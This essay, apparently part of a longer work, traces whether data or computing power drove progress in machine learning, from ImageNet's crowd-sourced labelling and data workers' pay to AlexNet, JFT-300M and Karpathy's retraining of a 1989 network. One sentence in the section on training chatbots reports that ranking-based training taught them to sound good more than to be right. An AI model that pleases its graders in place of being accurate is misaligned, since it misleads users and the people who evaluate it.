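The best-known objection to this style of research came from the linguist Noam Chomsky at a 2011 symposium at MIT. According to the transcript in Language Log's *Keynote Panel*, he complained that researchers had begun to count "approximating unanalyzed data" as success, which he believed was new in the history of science. He said that statistical analysis of videos of swarming bees could predict the next swarm better than bee scientists can, but that the scientists would not care because prediction is not their goal.

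Chomsky added that the only successful statistical methods he knew of had some property of language built in. His example was how children pick out words in continuous speech. In the 1950s he had assumed that a word ends where the next sound becomes hard to predict. Charles Yang later showed that in English this method finds syllables instead, and that it finds words much better with the added assumption that each word has a single main stress.

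Norvig replied that science has always needed accurate description as well as insight, and gave the spelling rule "I before E except after C" as an example. In a trillion words of text, "I before E" alone is right 79% of the time. Adding the exception lowers this to 75%, because "cie", as in "science" and "ancient", is almost three times as common as "cei". A large table of letter sequences would predict spelling far better than either rule, but Norvig admitted that it would give no concise insight into how spelling works. He thought researchers could still learn from a model too big to inspect by studying where it fails and how it improves with more data.

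Chomsky's complaint about explanation is compatible with the claim that data improved performance. In his bee example, he assumes that more videos give better predictions. His claim that statistics succeed only with built-in properties of language does challenge it, but looks weaker now that GPT-3 has learned to write fluent English without any built-in rules of grammar.

### Word counts and learned representations

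The two men also disagreed about a famous pair of sentences. In 1957 Chomsky argued that English speakers had never encountered either "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" or the same words in reverse, although only the first is grammatical. Pereira showed in 2001 that a statistical model trained on newspaper text assigns the first a probability 200,000 times higher. His model sorted words into categories, so an unfamiliar sentence could still match a familiar pattern. Norvig repeated the test with a simpler model that had no categories, trained on books from 1800 to 1954, and got a ratio of about 10,000. The tests differed too much in their texts and methods to show how much the categories helped.

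Eight years later, Pereira and his co-authors advised against this kind of abstraction. For many tasks, they wrote, a learner needs only words and combinations of words. They warned that abstract representations with no counterpart in language, such as clusters of words found by a program, are hard to learn and check, and tend to lose information.

Deep learning succeeded by learning representations instead of storing counts of phrases. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers. Words with similar uses end up with similar numbers, so what the network learns from "taller than him" also helps it with "shorter than her". In a table of counts, these phrases are two unrelated entries.

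The weaknesses of tables were already known. *nlp and search free your mind*, a 2007 post on Pereira's blog Earning My Turns, had warned that many important events occur too rarely to give reliable probabilities, however large the collection. Some errors would remain even with unlimited text. In "She never, ever, ever, ever fiddles", the verb depends on "she", five words back, but a table of five-word sequences includes only the previous four. Chomsky had made this criticism in 1957, and Norvig accepted it for models that use only a fixed number of preceding words. By 2011 Norvig wanted a probabilistic model that also covered syntax, meaning and context.

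Norvig made a similar concession in 2009 to Pickens, who had observed that different sciences often invent the same idea under different names, with few citations connecting them. Norvig agreed that the field could not yet match ideas across completely different vocabularies. Counting shared words helps little with this task, but learned representations can place differently worded texts close together.

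The essay's advice to learn from unlabelled text held up much better than its choice of model. But following that advice with neural networks takes far more computation than counting word sequences, which requires only a few operations per word. Training GPT-3 took about a trillion operations per token, according to the formula for training compute.

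## ImageNet and the people who label data

The 2009 Google essay "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" advised researchers to use data that people already produce instead of hoping for labels. That was hard to do with photographs, because few of the billions on the web came with an accurate description of what they showed. That year, Fei-Fei Li's group at Princeton University presented ImageNet, a collection of 3.2 million photographs that the group had paid people around the world to check.

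### Why Li worked on data

When ImageNet began, the most popular dataset for object recognition covered twenty kinds of object. Li and Krishna (2022), in *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars*, recall that most of the field was working on models and that a focus on data was "fairly contrarian". Li's group assumed that even the best algorithm would fail on new photographs if its training set did not reflect the variety of the world. A dog, for example, may be a poodle or a German shepherd, and it may be lying down, running or wearing a bandana.

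*Where have we been?* (Li and Deng, 2017), a set of slides on the project's history, connects this idea to memorisation. Flexible models can memorise a small training set, so researchers with little data had to use simple models or build in knowledge of objects by hand. A much larger training set would make flexible models worth trying.

Li also compared computers to children learning to recognize objects. By one estimate, a six-year-old has seen about 3,000 distinct objects, and Li thought a computer would likewise need many examples of each kind. The comparison is loose, because children also handle objects and watch them move, and nobody names most of the objects for them.

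Few colleagues were persuaded. *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind* (Schwarz, 2025) quotes Olga Russakovsky, who worked on ImageNet as a graduate student: "Prestige comes from building models." Jia Deng, the student who did much of the early work, remembers critics asking why anyone would try to recognise thousands of kinds of object when programs could not yet recognise one reliably. Li answered that the programs failed on one kind because they had too few examples of it to learn from.

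### How the group built ImageNet

The categories came from WordNet, a database of English begun by the psychologist George Miller. It groups words with the same meaning and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that "husky" comes under "working dog", "dog", "carnivore" and "mammal". The Google essay described ontologies of this kind as too expensive to write, but linguists had already spent two decades writing this one. WordNet had about 80,000 groups of nouns. In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) planned to illustrate most of them with 500 to 1,000 photographs each, about 50 million in all.

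The ImageNet team found candidate photographs with image search engines. Only about 10% of search results showed the right object, so the team needed around 10,000 candidates per category. A search engine returns far fewer than that for one query, so the team also searched for variants, such as "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound" for "whippet", and translated queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

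Somebody then had to look at all the candidates. Li first thought of paying undergraduates $10 an hour. Li and Deng's slides estimate the work for 40,000 categories, with three people checking each image at two images per second:

40,000 × 10,000 × 3 ÷ 2 = 600 million seconds

That is 19 years of work around the clock, or about 80 years of 40-hour weeks. A hundred students could have finished in under a year, but at $10 an hour they would have cost $1.7 million, and Li's applications for federal grants had all failed.

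The group next tried having programs choose the photographs and people correct the results. They gave this up because a collection chosen by a program can be no better than the best algorithms of its time. Banko and Brill had run into a similar problem when their classifiers labelled their own training text.

Then a graduate student told Li about Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can pay people to do small tasks. Each worker saw a set of candidate photographs with a definition of the category and a link to Wikipedia, and marked the ones that contained the object. Workers made mistakes and some ignored the instructions, so several people voted on each image.

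Deng and colleagues varied the number of votes they collected for each image. For each category, at least ten workers first voted on a random sample of images. The group used these votes to calculate how likely an image was to belong to the category after any combination of yes and no votes. They then collected votes on each remaining image until this probability reached a set threshold.

| Yes votes | No votes | Probability that the image shows a cat | Probability that it shows a Burmese cat |
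|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7% | 23% |
| 1 | 0 | 85% | 69% |
| 1 | 1 | 46% | 49% |
| 2 | 0 | 97% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 85% | 68% |
| 3 | 0 | 99% | 90% |

With a threshold of 95%, for example, two yes votes are enough to accept an image as a cat, but three are too few to accept one as a Burmese cat. The rule saved money on easy images, which left more to spend on images that people found hard to judge.

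ImageNet grew quickly once the system worked. According to the website History of Data Science, it contained no images in July 2008, three million that December and more than 11 million in April 2010. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019) gives the final totals as 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, well short of the original plan but far larger than any earlier collection of its kind. Li and Deng count 49,000 workers from 167 countries between 2007 and 2010. From 2010 the group ran an annual competition on about 1.4 million of the images, in 1,000 categories. A neural network won it by a wide margin in 2012.

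The 2009 paper includes a small test of whether the checking was worth paying for. Deng and colleagues had a program identify animals by finding the most similar photographs in the collection. It did better with the checked photographs than with the raw search results, although there were more than ten times as many raw results. The raw collection's size did not outweigh its faults in this case, where about nine in ten search results were wrong, although the Google essay had argued that size could do so.

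### Pay and conditions

*A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) tracked 2,676 workers performing 3.8 million tasks of all kinds. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4% earned more than $7.25, the US federal minimum wage. Part of the reason is that workers are not paid for time spent searching for tasks, for tasks they abandon, or for work that the customer rejects.

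The average customer nonetheless paid more than $11 an hour. The two figures differ because the customers who paid least posted much more work. If one customer offers ten tasks at $20 an hour and another offers a thousand at $2, the average customer pays $11, but almost all the work pays $2.

These figures cover the whole platform some years after ImageNet, so they give only a rough estimate of what ImageNet's workers earned. At $2 an hour, the work that would have cost $1.7 million with students would have cost about $330,000. Low pay was probably one reason a young professor without a large grant could build the collection at all.

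*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, calls this labelling "ghost work", a term that the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri coined. Near the end of their slides, Li and Deng name 34 contributors, friends and advisers, and then list "49k Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers".

### Errors in the labels and the categories for people

Deng and colleagues had an independent group check images from 80 randomly chosen categories, and 99.7% of the labels were correct. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports a further check of the competition images, which found five errors and again put the share of correct labels at 99.7%.

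Later checks found many more problems. Specialists who examined the wild-animal categories among the competition's 1,000 judged 12% of the images to be wrongly labelled, and in some categories more than 90%. Many categories also overlapped or had unclear definitions.

Both results can be right, because voting removes only the mistakes that people make independently. If most people cannot tell two similar species apart, they will agree on the wrong answer, and a second group of non-specialists will confirm it. The form of the question also matters. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) points out that workers only had to confirm that a suggested object was present, not choose the best label for the picture. A photograph with several objects could therefore fit several categories while the collection listed only one.

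The categories for people caused more serious trouble. WordNet is a record of English vocabulary, so its nouns for people include slurs and many words for traits that a photograph can't show. The group had used these nouns as search terms and then asked workers to confirm that strangers in photographs matched them.

In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, ImageNet's team reviewed 2,832 categories for people and judged 1,593 of them unsafe, meaning offensive or potentially offensive. Of the rest, they considered only 158 easy to recognise from a picture. *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024) argues that filtering does not solve the problem, because any fixed set of categories for human identity assumes that appearance shows what a person is. Removing categories from the official version also leaves older copies unchanged. Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset* warns that harmful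 categories remain in versions still used for training, and that a model can carry what it learned from them into other tasks.

### From checking photographs to writing examinations

The ImageNet method works only for questions that almost anyone can answer. Li and Krishna note that Mechanical Turk could not produce a good collection of medical scans, because reading them takes scarce and expensive expertise, and regulations restrict who may see them. The same difficulty arose in many other fields with language models.

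A model trained only to predict the next token continues a text, which is often not what a user wants. To turn one into a chatbot, developers hire people to write good answers to sample questions and to rank the model's own answers. A second model learns from these rankings to score answers, and developers train the chatbot to earn higher scores. Developers also need examples of what the chatbot should refuse to write. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had given some of this work to the outsourcing firm Sama, whose workers in Kenya labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for between $1.32 and $2 an hour after tax. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), a report on American data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists low wages, unpaid training, time pressure and a lack of mental health protection, though it also says that workers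 value the flexibility.

Training on rankings taught chatbots to sound good more than to be right. Programming was easier, because a computer can run code and check the result, so a model can learn by trial and error. A financial analysis or an advertisement can't be checked this way, so developers have paid professionals to write problems with detailed checklists for grading the answers. A lawyer might write a question about a contract and award points for naming the right statute, noticing a missed deadline and not inventing a precedent. Another model can then use the checklist to grade thousands of attempts.

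*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese version of a report by *The Verge* and *New York Magazine*, includes the account of a worker given the pseudonym Katya. She had lost her work in content marketing to AI and signed on with Mercor, a firm that recruits professionals to produce training data. She had to install monitoring software. Several hundred people on her project were writing questions, ideal answers and checklists, and each task took hours. Nobody told her whose model she was training. The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor later announced that it was cancelled. Her next offer arrived on a Sunday evening, and the first meeting was 45 minutes after she signed.

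Pay for specialists is far above Mechanical Turk rates. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) reports that Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing recruit bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors, some for hundreds of dollars an hour. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising $400 an hour for attorneys in October 2026. Advertised rates are not the same as annual earnings, as Katya's experience shows.

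The firms have grown quickly. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, said in July 2026 that its revenue was running at more than $2 billion a year, twice the level of four months earlier, according to 中财网's *Mercor估值飙至200亿美元 AI收入四个月翻倍* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. In November, Foody (2026) announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that investors had put in $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. The business is also precarious because it depends on a few large customers. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor had lost its work for Meta because of a security breach.

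Scale AI's platform, Outlier, has more than 900,000 freelance workers, according to *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) by noyb, a European privacy group. In October 2026, noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. It objects to extensive tracking of the workers and to biometric identity checks they must pass to earn money. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Scale AI rejected the allegations the next day, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. By early November, regulators had not established any wrongdoing.

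### Labour in the accounts of progress

ImageNet's labels came from the work of 49,000 people, together with WordNet and the voting rule. Figures for training compute don't include any of this work. If a programmer shuffles the labels at random, so that a photograph of a whippet may be labeled "teapot", training takes exactly as many operations as before, but the model learns nothing useful about new photographs.

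Defenders of compute-centric forecasts can reply that labelling is a small expense. Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion a year in 2025, and adding Mercor's $2 billion brings the three firms' total to around $4 billion a year from all their customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024.

Labelling once cost more than computing. At the speed in Li and Deng's estimate, checking the candidate images for the competition's 1,000 categories takes about 4,200 hours, or about $8,300 at $2 an hour. The network that won in 2012 trained for about a week on two graphics cards that cost roughly $500 each. Labelling may again become a larger share of the expense, because chips perform more operations per dollar every year while an attorney's hour does not get cheaper. But developers can use one checklist to grade any number of attempts,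 so they may not need ten times the expert hours to use ten times the compute.

A low price is poor evidence of a small contribution. If we measure the contribution of labels by how much of a setback losing them would cause, cheap labels could still account for most of a model's accuracy, as the shuffled labels show. Price matters more to whether labels are a bottleneck. If developers can buy all the labels they need for a fraction of what they spend on chips, labels will rarely determine when a new ability arrives, and a forecaster can reasonably leave them out. In 2007, however, Li could not afford the labels until she heard about Mechanical Turk, and most of her colleagues did not think them worth buying. A forecast based on the price of chips could not have predicted that ImageNet would exist by 2010.

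## Whether chips or data explain the breakthrough of 2012

Forecasters were dating human-level AI by the price of chips well before ImageNet existed. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, argued that AI programs improve at the pace at which researchers get faster computers. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, began with the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs do similar work. The retina picks out about a million edges and movements ten times a second, and a program needs about 100 instructions for each:

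1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated the brain's speed at 100 trillion instructions per second. He extended the trend in computer prices and expected home computers to reach this speed before 2030. Ray Kurzweil made a similar forecast in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. His estimate for the brain was a hundred times higher, but he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by about 2020 and the software to follow by 2029.

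Moravec also blamed AI's disappointing record on a lack of computing power. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but AI researchers were short of money and kept using machines that performed about a million instructions per second. After 1990 the power available to them doubled every year, and programs began to read text and recognise speech. He concluded that many old ideas had needed only faster machines to work.

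The revival of neural networks looked like another such case. Most researchers had given up on networks trained by backpropagation, a procedure from the 1980s that calculates how each parameter affects the loss. The same procedure then succeeded on much faster chips. A pioneer of the supercomputer company Thinking Machines told Web of Stories, an archive of recorded interviews, that the company's computers had been thousands of times too slow for neural networks. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who kept working on such networks while they were out of favor, used the title "It's the Hardware, Stupid!" for a section of his *Annotated history of modern AI* (2022).

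But data became cheaper and more plentiful over the same years, so timing alone cannot separate the effects of chips and data. One of Moravec's examples is a speech recogniser that learned from hundreds of hours of recordings, which thousands of volunteers made in return for pizza and ice cream. In replies to commentators published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), he wrote that human intuition requires "Teraops as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge", but he based his forecast date only on the teraops (trillions of operations per second).

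### The network that won

The 2012 ImageNet winner, usually called AlexNet after Alex Krizhevsky, came from the University of Toronto. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of their 2012 paper) describes a network with eight layers and 60 million parameters. The first five layers are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small sets of parameters to every part of a picture, so a pattern learned in one corner can be recognised in another. The network trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs for five to six days, using two graphics cards made for video games.

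The competition counted an answer as wrong if the correct label was not among a program's five best guesses. The Toronto entry had an error of 15.3%, and the runner-up had 26.2%. The Toronto entry averaged the predictions of seven networks. A single network had an error of 18.2%, and averaging five reduced it to 16.4%. Adding two networks that the team had first trained on all 15 million images then in ImageNet reduced it to 15.3%.

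AlexNet needed about 1.4 billion floating-point operations (FLOP) to classify one picture. Training took about three times as many per picture on each pass, and the team made about 90 passes through the training set, for a total of roughly 4.6 × 10^17 FLOP. Training GPT-3 later took about 700,000 times as many.

Both data and hardware limited the size of AlexNet. Choosing one of 1,000 labels conveys about 10 bits of information, so 1.2 million labels supply about 12 million bits, too few to determine 60 million parameters. To keep the network from memorising the photographs, the team trained it on random crops and mirror images of them, which multiplied the number of possible training pictures by 2,048. Without this, they write, they would have had to use much smaller networks. The 1.2 million photographs were still enough to train networks too large for the memory of one graphics card, so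 the team used two. They expected both faster chips and bigger datasets to improve their results.

### The case for chips

Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* compares AlexNet with a network that Yann LeCun described in 1998 for reading documents. The designs were similar, but LeCun's seven-layer network had only 60,000 parameters. ImageNet had been available since 2009, and the winners of the 2010 and 2011 competitions used it to train support vector machines, an established method without layers of learned features. The 2011 winner barely improved on the 2010 one. The runner-up in 2012 had access to the same competition images as AlexNet's Toronto team, so the size of that collection cannot explain the 11-point gap between them.

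Two years earlier, a group in Switzerland had shown what graphics cards could do with old methods and old data. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) used MNIST, a 1998 collection of 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. The group trained plain networks, without convolutional layers, by ordinary backpropagation. A graphics card ran the training about 40 times as fast as a standard processor. At that ratio, AlexNet's six days of training would have taken about eight months on a standard processor.

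The largest network, with 12 million parameters, trained for almost five days and misclassified 35 of the 10,000 test digits, an error rate of 0.35%. The best previous published results, from more complicated methods, were 0.39% and 0.40%. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware may matter more than progress in algorithms.

A lead of four digits in 10,000 could be luck. The comparison among plain networks is more convincing. One from 2003 had an error rate of 0.70%, while the group's smallest, with 1.3 million parameters, had 0.49%. Making these networks bigger lowered the error, and training would have taken months without graphics cards.

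Before every epoch, the group's program distorted all 60,000 digits afresh by rotating, stretching and slanting them, and by adding wobbles that imitate an unsteady hand. Cireşan and colleagues describe the result as a "virtually infinite supply" of training examples, and use it to explain why a network with 12 million parameters did not memorise the digits. The number of parameter updates they report implies that the largest network trained on more than 80 million distorted digits. The graphics card therefore let the group train a bigger network and also use over a thousand times as many distinct pictures.

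Distortion works because people know which changes leave a label correct. A slanted 4 is still a 4, and the group rotated 1s and 7s less than other digits because the two look alike. But no distortion turns a photograph of a poodle into one of a German shepherd, so training a network to recognise both breeds still requires photographs of each.

### The case for data

Geoffrey Hinton, the senior member of the Toronto team, blamed shortages of both inputs for the long failure of neural networks. In *The ups and downs of back propagation*, a 2012 lecture, he said that computers had been thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets hundreds of times too small. Researchers had also started training from badly chosen parameter values. Gao, in *A brief history of deep learning*, a set of course slides, gives another version of his list:

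- The labelled datasets were thousands of times too small.
- The computers were millions of times too slow.
- Researchers chose the starting values of the parameters "in a stupid way".
- They used the wrong non-linearity, the function that each unit in a network applies to its input.

Training a network with a thousand times the parameters on a thousand times the examples takes about a million times the compute. Computers were "millions of times too slow" partly because they would have had so much more data to process, so the larger numbers for compute do not make it the more important input.

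The other two items concern algorithms. AlexNet used a simpler non-linearity that sets negative inputs to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that a smaller network reached a given error on the training images six times faster with this function than with the usual one. That is a compute multiplier of about six, meaning that training with the new function takes about a sixth of the compute to reach the same performance. They write that they could not have experimented with such large networks without this function.

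A thought experiment by the economist Robin Hanson helps separate the shortage of chips from the shortage of data. He asked Moravec whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer. If so, Hanson pointed out, a funder could speed up progress by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. According to Moravec, the fastest experimental supercomputers of 1998 performed a few trillion instructions per second and cost tens of millions of dollars. AlexNet's two cards cost about $1,000 together and had a theoretical peak of about 3 trillion operations per second.

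If a funder had followed Hanson's suggestion in 1998, a neural network researcher could have had AlexNet's raw speed 14 years early. Using it would have been difficult, because dividing one network among thousands of processors slows training. The researcher would also have lacked ImageNet. Understanding AI likewise says that LeCun would have lacked the images even with a big enough supercomputer.

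### Wissner-Gross's six breakthroughs

In *Datasets Over Algorithms*, published by Edge, Alexander Wissner-Gross (2016) tried to settle the question by comparing the age of the main algorithm with the age of the main dataset for each of six well-known advances.

| Year | Advance | Age of algorithm | Age of dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Human-level speech recognition | 10 years | 3 years |
| 1997 | IBM's Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess | 14 years | 6 years |
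| 2005 | Google's translation from Arabic and Chinese | 17 years | under 1 year |
| 2011 | IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | 20 years | 1 year |
| 2014 | Google's GoogLeNet recognises objects | 25 years | 4 years |
| 2015 | DeepMind's program plays 29 Atari games | 23 years | 2 years |

The algorithms were 18 years old on average and the datasets less than three. Wissner-Gross cautiously suggested that datasets had been the limiting factor and that the right algorithms are often already in the literature.

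He picked the six cases himself, and all of them are successes. A fair test would also include large datasets that led to nothing for a decade, and new algorithms that worked immediately on old data. One of the six is also doubtful. Speech recognisers had supposedly reached human level in 1994, but in 2003 Moore still judged them far behind people.

Wissner-Gross's dating method also favours his conclusion. He dates an algorithm from the first proposal of its general type, but may date a dataset from its latest update. His list gives Watson's text collection as one year old because IBM had updated it the year before, although it included Wikipedia, which began in 2001. It gives GoogLeNet's algorithm as 25 years old because convolutional networks date from 1989, although nobody had described a 22-layer network like GoogLeNet at that time. If he had dated the algorithm from its latest update,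 as he did Watson's text, it would have been new.

The list also leaves out hardware. Deep Blue's dataset was a collection of 700,000 grandmaster games, but Moravec attributes the machine's victory mainly to 256 special-purpose chips that examined 200 million positions per second. He reports that chess programs rose from very poor play to world-champion level over forty years, as the number of move sequences they could explore grew ten-million-fold. The collection of games, already six years old when Deep Blue won, is therefore a weak candidate for what earlier programs lacked.

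Cireşan's 2010 work on handwritten digits is a clear counterexample to the view that breakthroughs require new data. Backpropagation was more than 20 years old by then and the MNIST dataset was 12, but Nvidia had released CUDA, the software that made its graphics cards practical for general computing, only three years earlier. The dates can't show whether chips or data explain AlexNet's success, because ImageNet and the graphics cards were both recent.

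There is still evidence that a good idea can go unused for a long time until people have the means to use it. In 2016 Wissner-Gross thought that the world might already have the algorithms and hardware for machines to write long creative works, complete human examinations and pass for human in conversation, and lack only the right training data. Language models have since done all of this, and they needed huge collections of text to do it. But they also needed far more compute than anyone had used by 2016, and they rely on the transformer, a network design that Google researchers proposed in 2017 (*Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, Communications of the ACM).

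### Five years on the same photographs

Image recognition after 2012 provided a natural experiment, because graphics cards became faster and networks bigger for five years while the largest standard training set stayed the same size, as Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) point out in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*. They trained a 101-layer network on the 1.2 million competition photographs and got an error of 6.1%. A single AlexNet, the fairest comparison, had an error of 18.2%, so the error fell by two thirds with no additional photographs.

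The newer network trained on the same pictures as AlexNet. Counting repeats, it processed about 160 million, compared with about 108 million for AlexNet, but it performed more than ten times as many operations on each one. It also had shortcuts between layers, which make very deep networks easier to train. The improvement came from both more compute and better algorithms, and Epoch AI later used statistical methods to estimate how much each contributed.

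More images therefore cannot explain the fall in error after 2012, but ImageNet's size may explain why the fall was possible. The 101-layer network would almost certainly have memorised Caltech 101, Li's earlier collection of about 9,000 images, and learned little from it. ImageNet was large enough in 2012 that researchers needed years to get the most out of it. Data was not the only limit on progress in those years, but losing ImageNet at any point would have been a huge setback.

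The experiment also does not show that a larger dataset would have been useless. Sun and colleagues attribute the standstill mainly to the lack of a larger set of images that people had checked, and ask whether the field had once again underestimated data.

### A network from 1989, retrained

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, tested the effects of algorithms and data on one of the earliest practical neural networks, which LeCun and his colleagues had built in 1989 to read handwritten digits. The network had 9,760 parameters, and training it on 7,291 small images took three days on a workstation, compared with 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop. The original images were apparently lost, so he used shrunken digits from MNIST instead. Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023) adapts the exercise for students.

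Karpathy first added modern techniques one at a time, keeping each. He then went back to the 1989 method and trained it on about seven times as many images. Finally, he combined the modern techniques with the larger dataset.

| Version | Training images | Mistakes on 2,007 test digits | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 method | 7,291 | 82 | 4.09% |
| With a modern loss function | 7,291 | 87 | 4.38% |
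| And a modern rule for adjusting parameters | 7,291 | 72 | 3.59% |
| And randomly shifted images | 7,291 | 43 | 2.19% |
| And dropout and a simpler non-linearity | 7,291 | 32 | 1.59% |
| 1989 method, more images | 50,000 | 54 | 2.74% |
| All modern techniques, more images | 50,000 | 24 | 1.25% |

The modern loss function eliminated every mistake on the training images but slightly increased mistakes on new images, because the network had memorised its training set. Dropout, which AlexNet also used, counters this by switching off random units during training.

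Modern techniques alone removed 50 mistakes and additional images alone removed 28, but together they removed only 58, so the two partly substitute for each other. After the modern techniques were added, the extra images removed only 8 more mistakes, a difference small enough to be chance. Averaged over the two orders in which they can be added, the techniques account for 40 of the 58 mistakes removed and the images for 18.

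That division depends on what counts as data. The most effective technique, shifting each training image by up to one pixel in a random direction, removed 29 mistakes. Karpathy notes that this simulates a larger training set. He also found that extra epochs without the shifts made little difference, so the benefit came from the variety of the images. If the shifted images count as data, more than half of the improvement from the modern techniques is also due to data.

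Karpathy did not test a larger network because he wanted to keep the time needed to read each digit the same. He expected further large gains to require one, and concluded that a researcher sent back to 1989 would eventually have needed a bigger computer to make further progress. Even his experiment with more images depended on the speed of a modern computer. It used 50,000 digits for 100 epochs, about 30 times as many presentations as the original training run, and would have taken the 1989 workstation about three months.

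## Training on hundreds of millions of images, 2015 to 2018

By 2014 people were uploading an estimated 1.8 billion photographs a day, far too many for workers to check as they had checked ImageNet. Even COCO, a much smaller collection of images with everyday objects outlined, took more than 20,000 hours to label. Facebook and Google therefore followed the advice of the 2009 essay and trained networks on descriptions that people and websites had already supplied.

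### Flickr captions

*Learning Visual Features from Large Weakly Supervised Data* (Joulin, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2015) used 99 million photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The labels were the words in each photograph's title, caption and hashtags, excluding the 500 most common words. Many of these words describe nothing visible, as in one caption where the photographer complains that his old camera is a brick to carry.

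The Facebook team trained AlexNet on subsets of different sizes and tested how well it predicted the words attached to new photographs. Its predictions improved a lot beyond one million images, but levelled off at around 50 million. To test whether the network had learned anything useful for other tasks, the team trained a simple classifier on its output. Although the Flickr network was trained on about 80 times as many images, it was roughly as useful as one trained on the ImageNet competition set. It scored 42.7% on recognising scenes, against 41.4% for the ImageNet network, but only 69.7% against 80.3% on flowers. With the newer GoogLeNet design, training on ImageNet's checked labels gave better results on all seven tests.

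Joulin and colleagues suspected that networks designed for ImageNet were too small to learn from such a varied collection. Sun and colleagues later agreed, and added that Flickr photographs are less diverse and have noisier labels than images on the web as a whole.

Too little training is a less likely explanation. The Facebook team reduced the size of the parameter adjustments only when error on held-out photographs stopped falling, and used each size for at least ten million photographs. Their rule implies 17 sizes, so every network processed at least 170 million photographs, counting repeats, however small its training set.

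### Google's 300 million images

Sun and colleagues had a larger collection at Google, JFT-300M, with 300 million images in 18,291 categories, including 1,165 kinds of animal and 5,720 kinds of vehicle. No person had checked the labels. A program selected the 375 million labels that seemed most reliable from over a billion image-label pairs, which came from the text and links of web pages and from users' behaviour. About 20% of the selected labels were wrong. For example, some pictures of tortoise-shell glasses were labelled "tortoise". The categories also varied greatly in size, with more than two million images of flowers but only 131 of train conductors.

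The team pretrained a 101-layer network on JFT-300M, a large general dataset, and then fine-tuned it, which means training it briefly on the task of interest. They had planned about ten epochs of pretraining on 50 graphics cards but stopped after four, which had already taken two months.

| Task (scores out of 100) | Pretrained on ImageNet | Pretrained on JFT-300M | Pretrained on ImageNet, then JFT-300M |
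|---|---|---|---|
| Finding objects, COCO | 34.3 | 36.7 | 37.4 |
| Finding objects, Pascal VOC | 76.3 | 81.4 | 81.3 |
| Outlining objects, Pascal VOC | 73.6 | 75.3 | 76.5 |
| Locating people's joints, COCO | 62.4 | 64.8 | 64.4 |

On ImageNet itself, the accuracy of the network's first guess rose from 77.5% to 79.2%, a small gain from 250 times as many images. More than a tenth of ImageNet's test photographs had near-duplicates in JFT-300M, but removing them barely changed the scores.

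Sun and colleagues pretrained the same network on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images from JFT-300M. Scores for finding and outlining objects grew log-linearly up to the full 300 million, with no plateau. The number of categories mattered much less. With 30 million images, a network scored 31.2 on COCO if the labels covered only ImageNet's categories and 31.9 if they covered all 18,291. Larger networks gained more from the extra images. Replacing ImageNet with JFT-300M improved the COCO score by about 1.9 points for a 50-layer network and 3 points for a 152-layer one.

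### More images or longer training?

Sun and colleagues scored each network after its fourth epoch. By then, the network trained on 10 million images had processed 40 million, counting repeats, and the one trained on 300 million had processed about 1.2 billion. Because the networks had the same architecture, training compute grew 30-fold along with the data. The log-linear curve of performance against dataset size is therefore equally a curve of performance against compute.

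The comparison with ImageNet also involves unequal amounts of training. The JFT-300M network trained for 36 million steps, each an adjustment of the parameters after 32 images, while the ImageNet network trained for 5 million. The extra steps probably don't fully explain the difference in results, because the ImageNet network had already made about 150 passes through its 1.2 million photographs and had little left to learn from them.

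Some of the published scores help to separate the effect of more images from the effect of longer training. With all 300 million images, the network scored 35.0 on COCO after 12 million steps, 36.1 after 24 million and 36.8 after 36 million. Four epochs on 100 million images also take about 12 million steps, and a network trained that way would score about 34.5 on a log-linear curve from 31.9 at 30 million images to 36.8 at 300 million. By this rough estimate, tripling the number of distinct images at the same number of steps added half a point, and tripling the steps then added 1.8 points.

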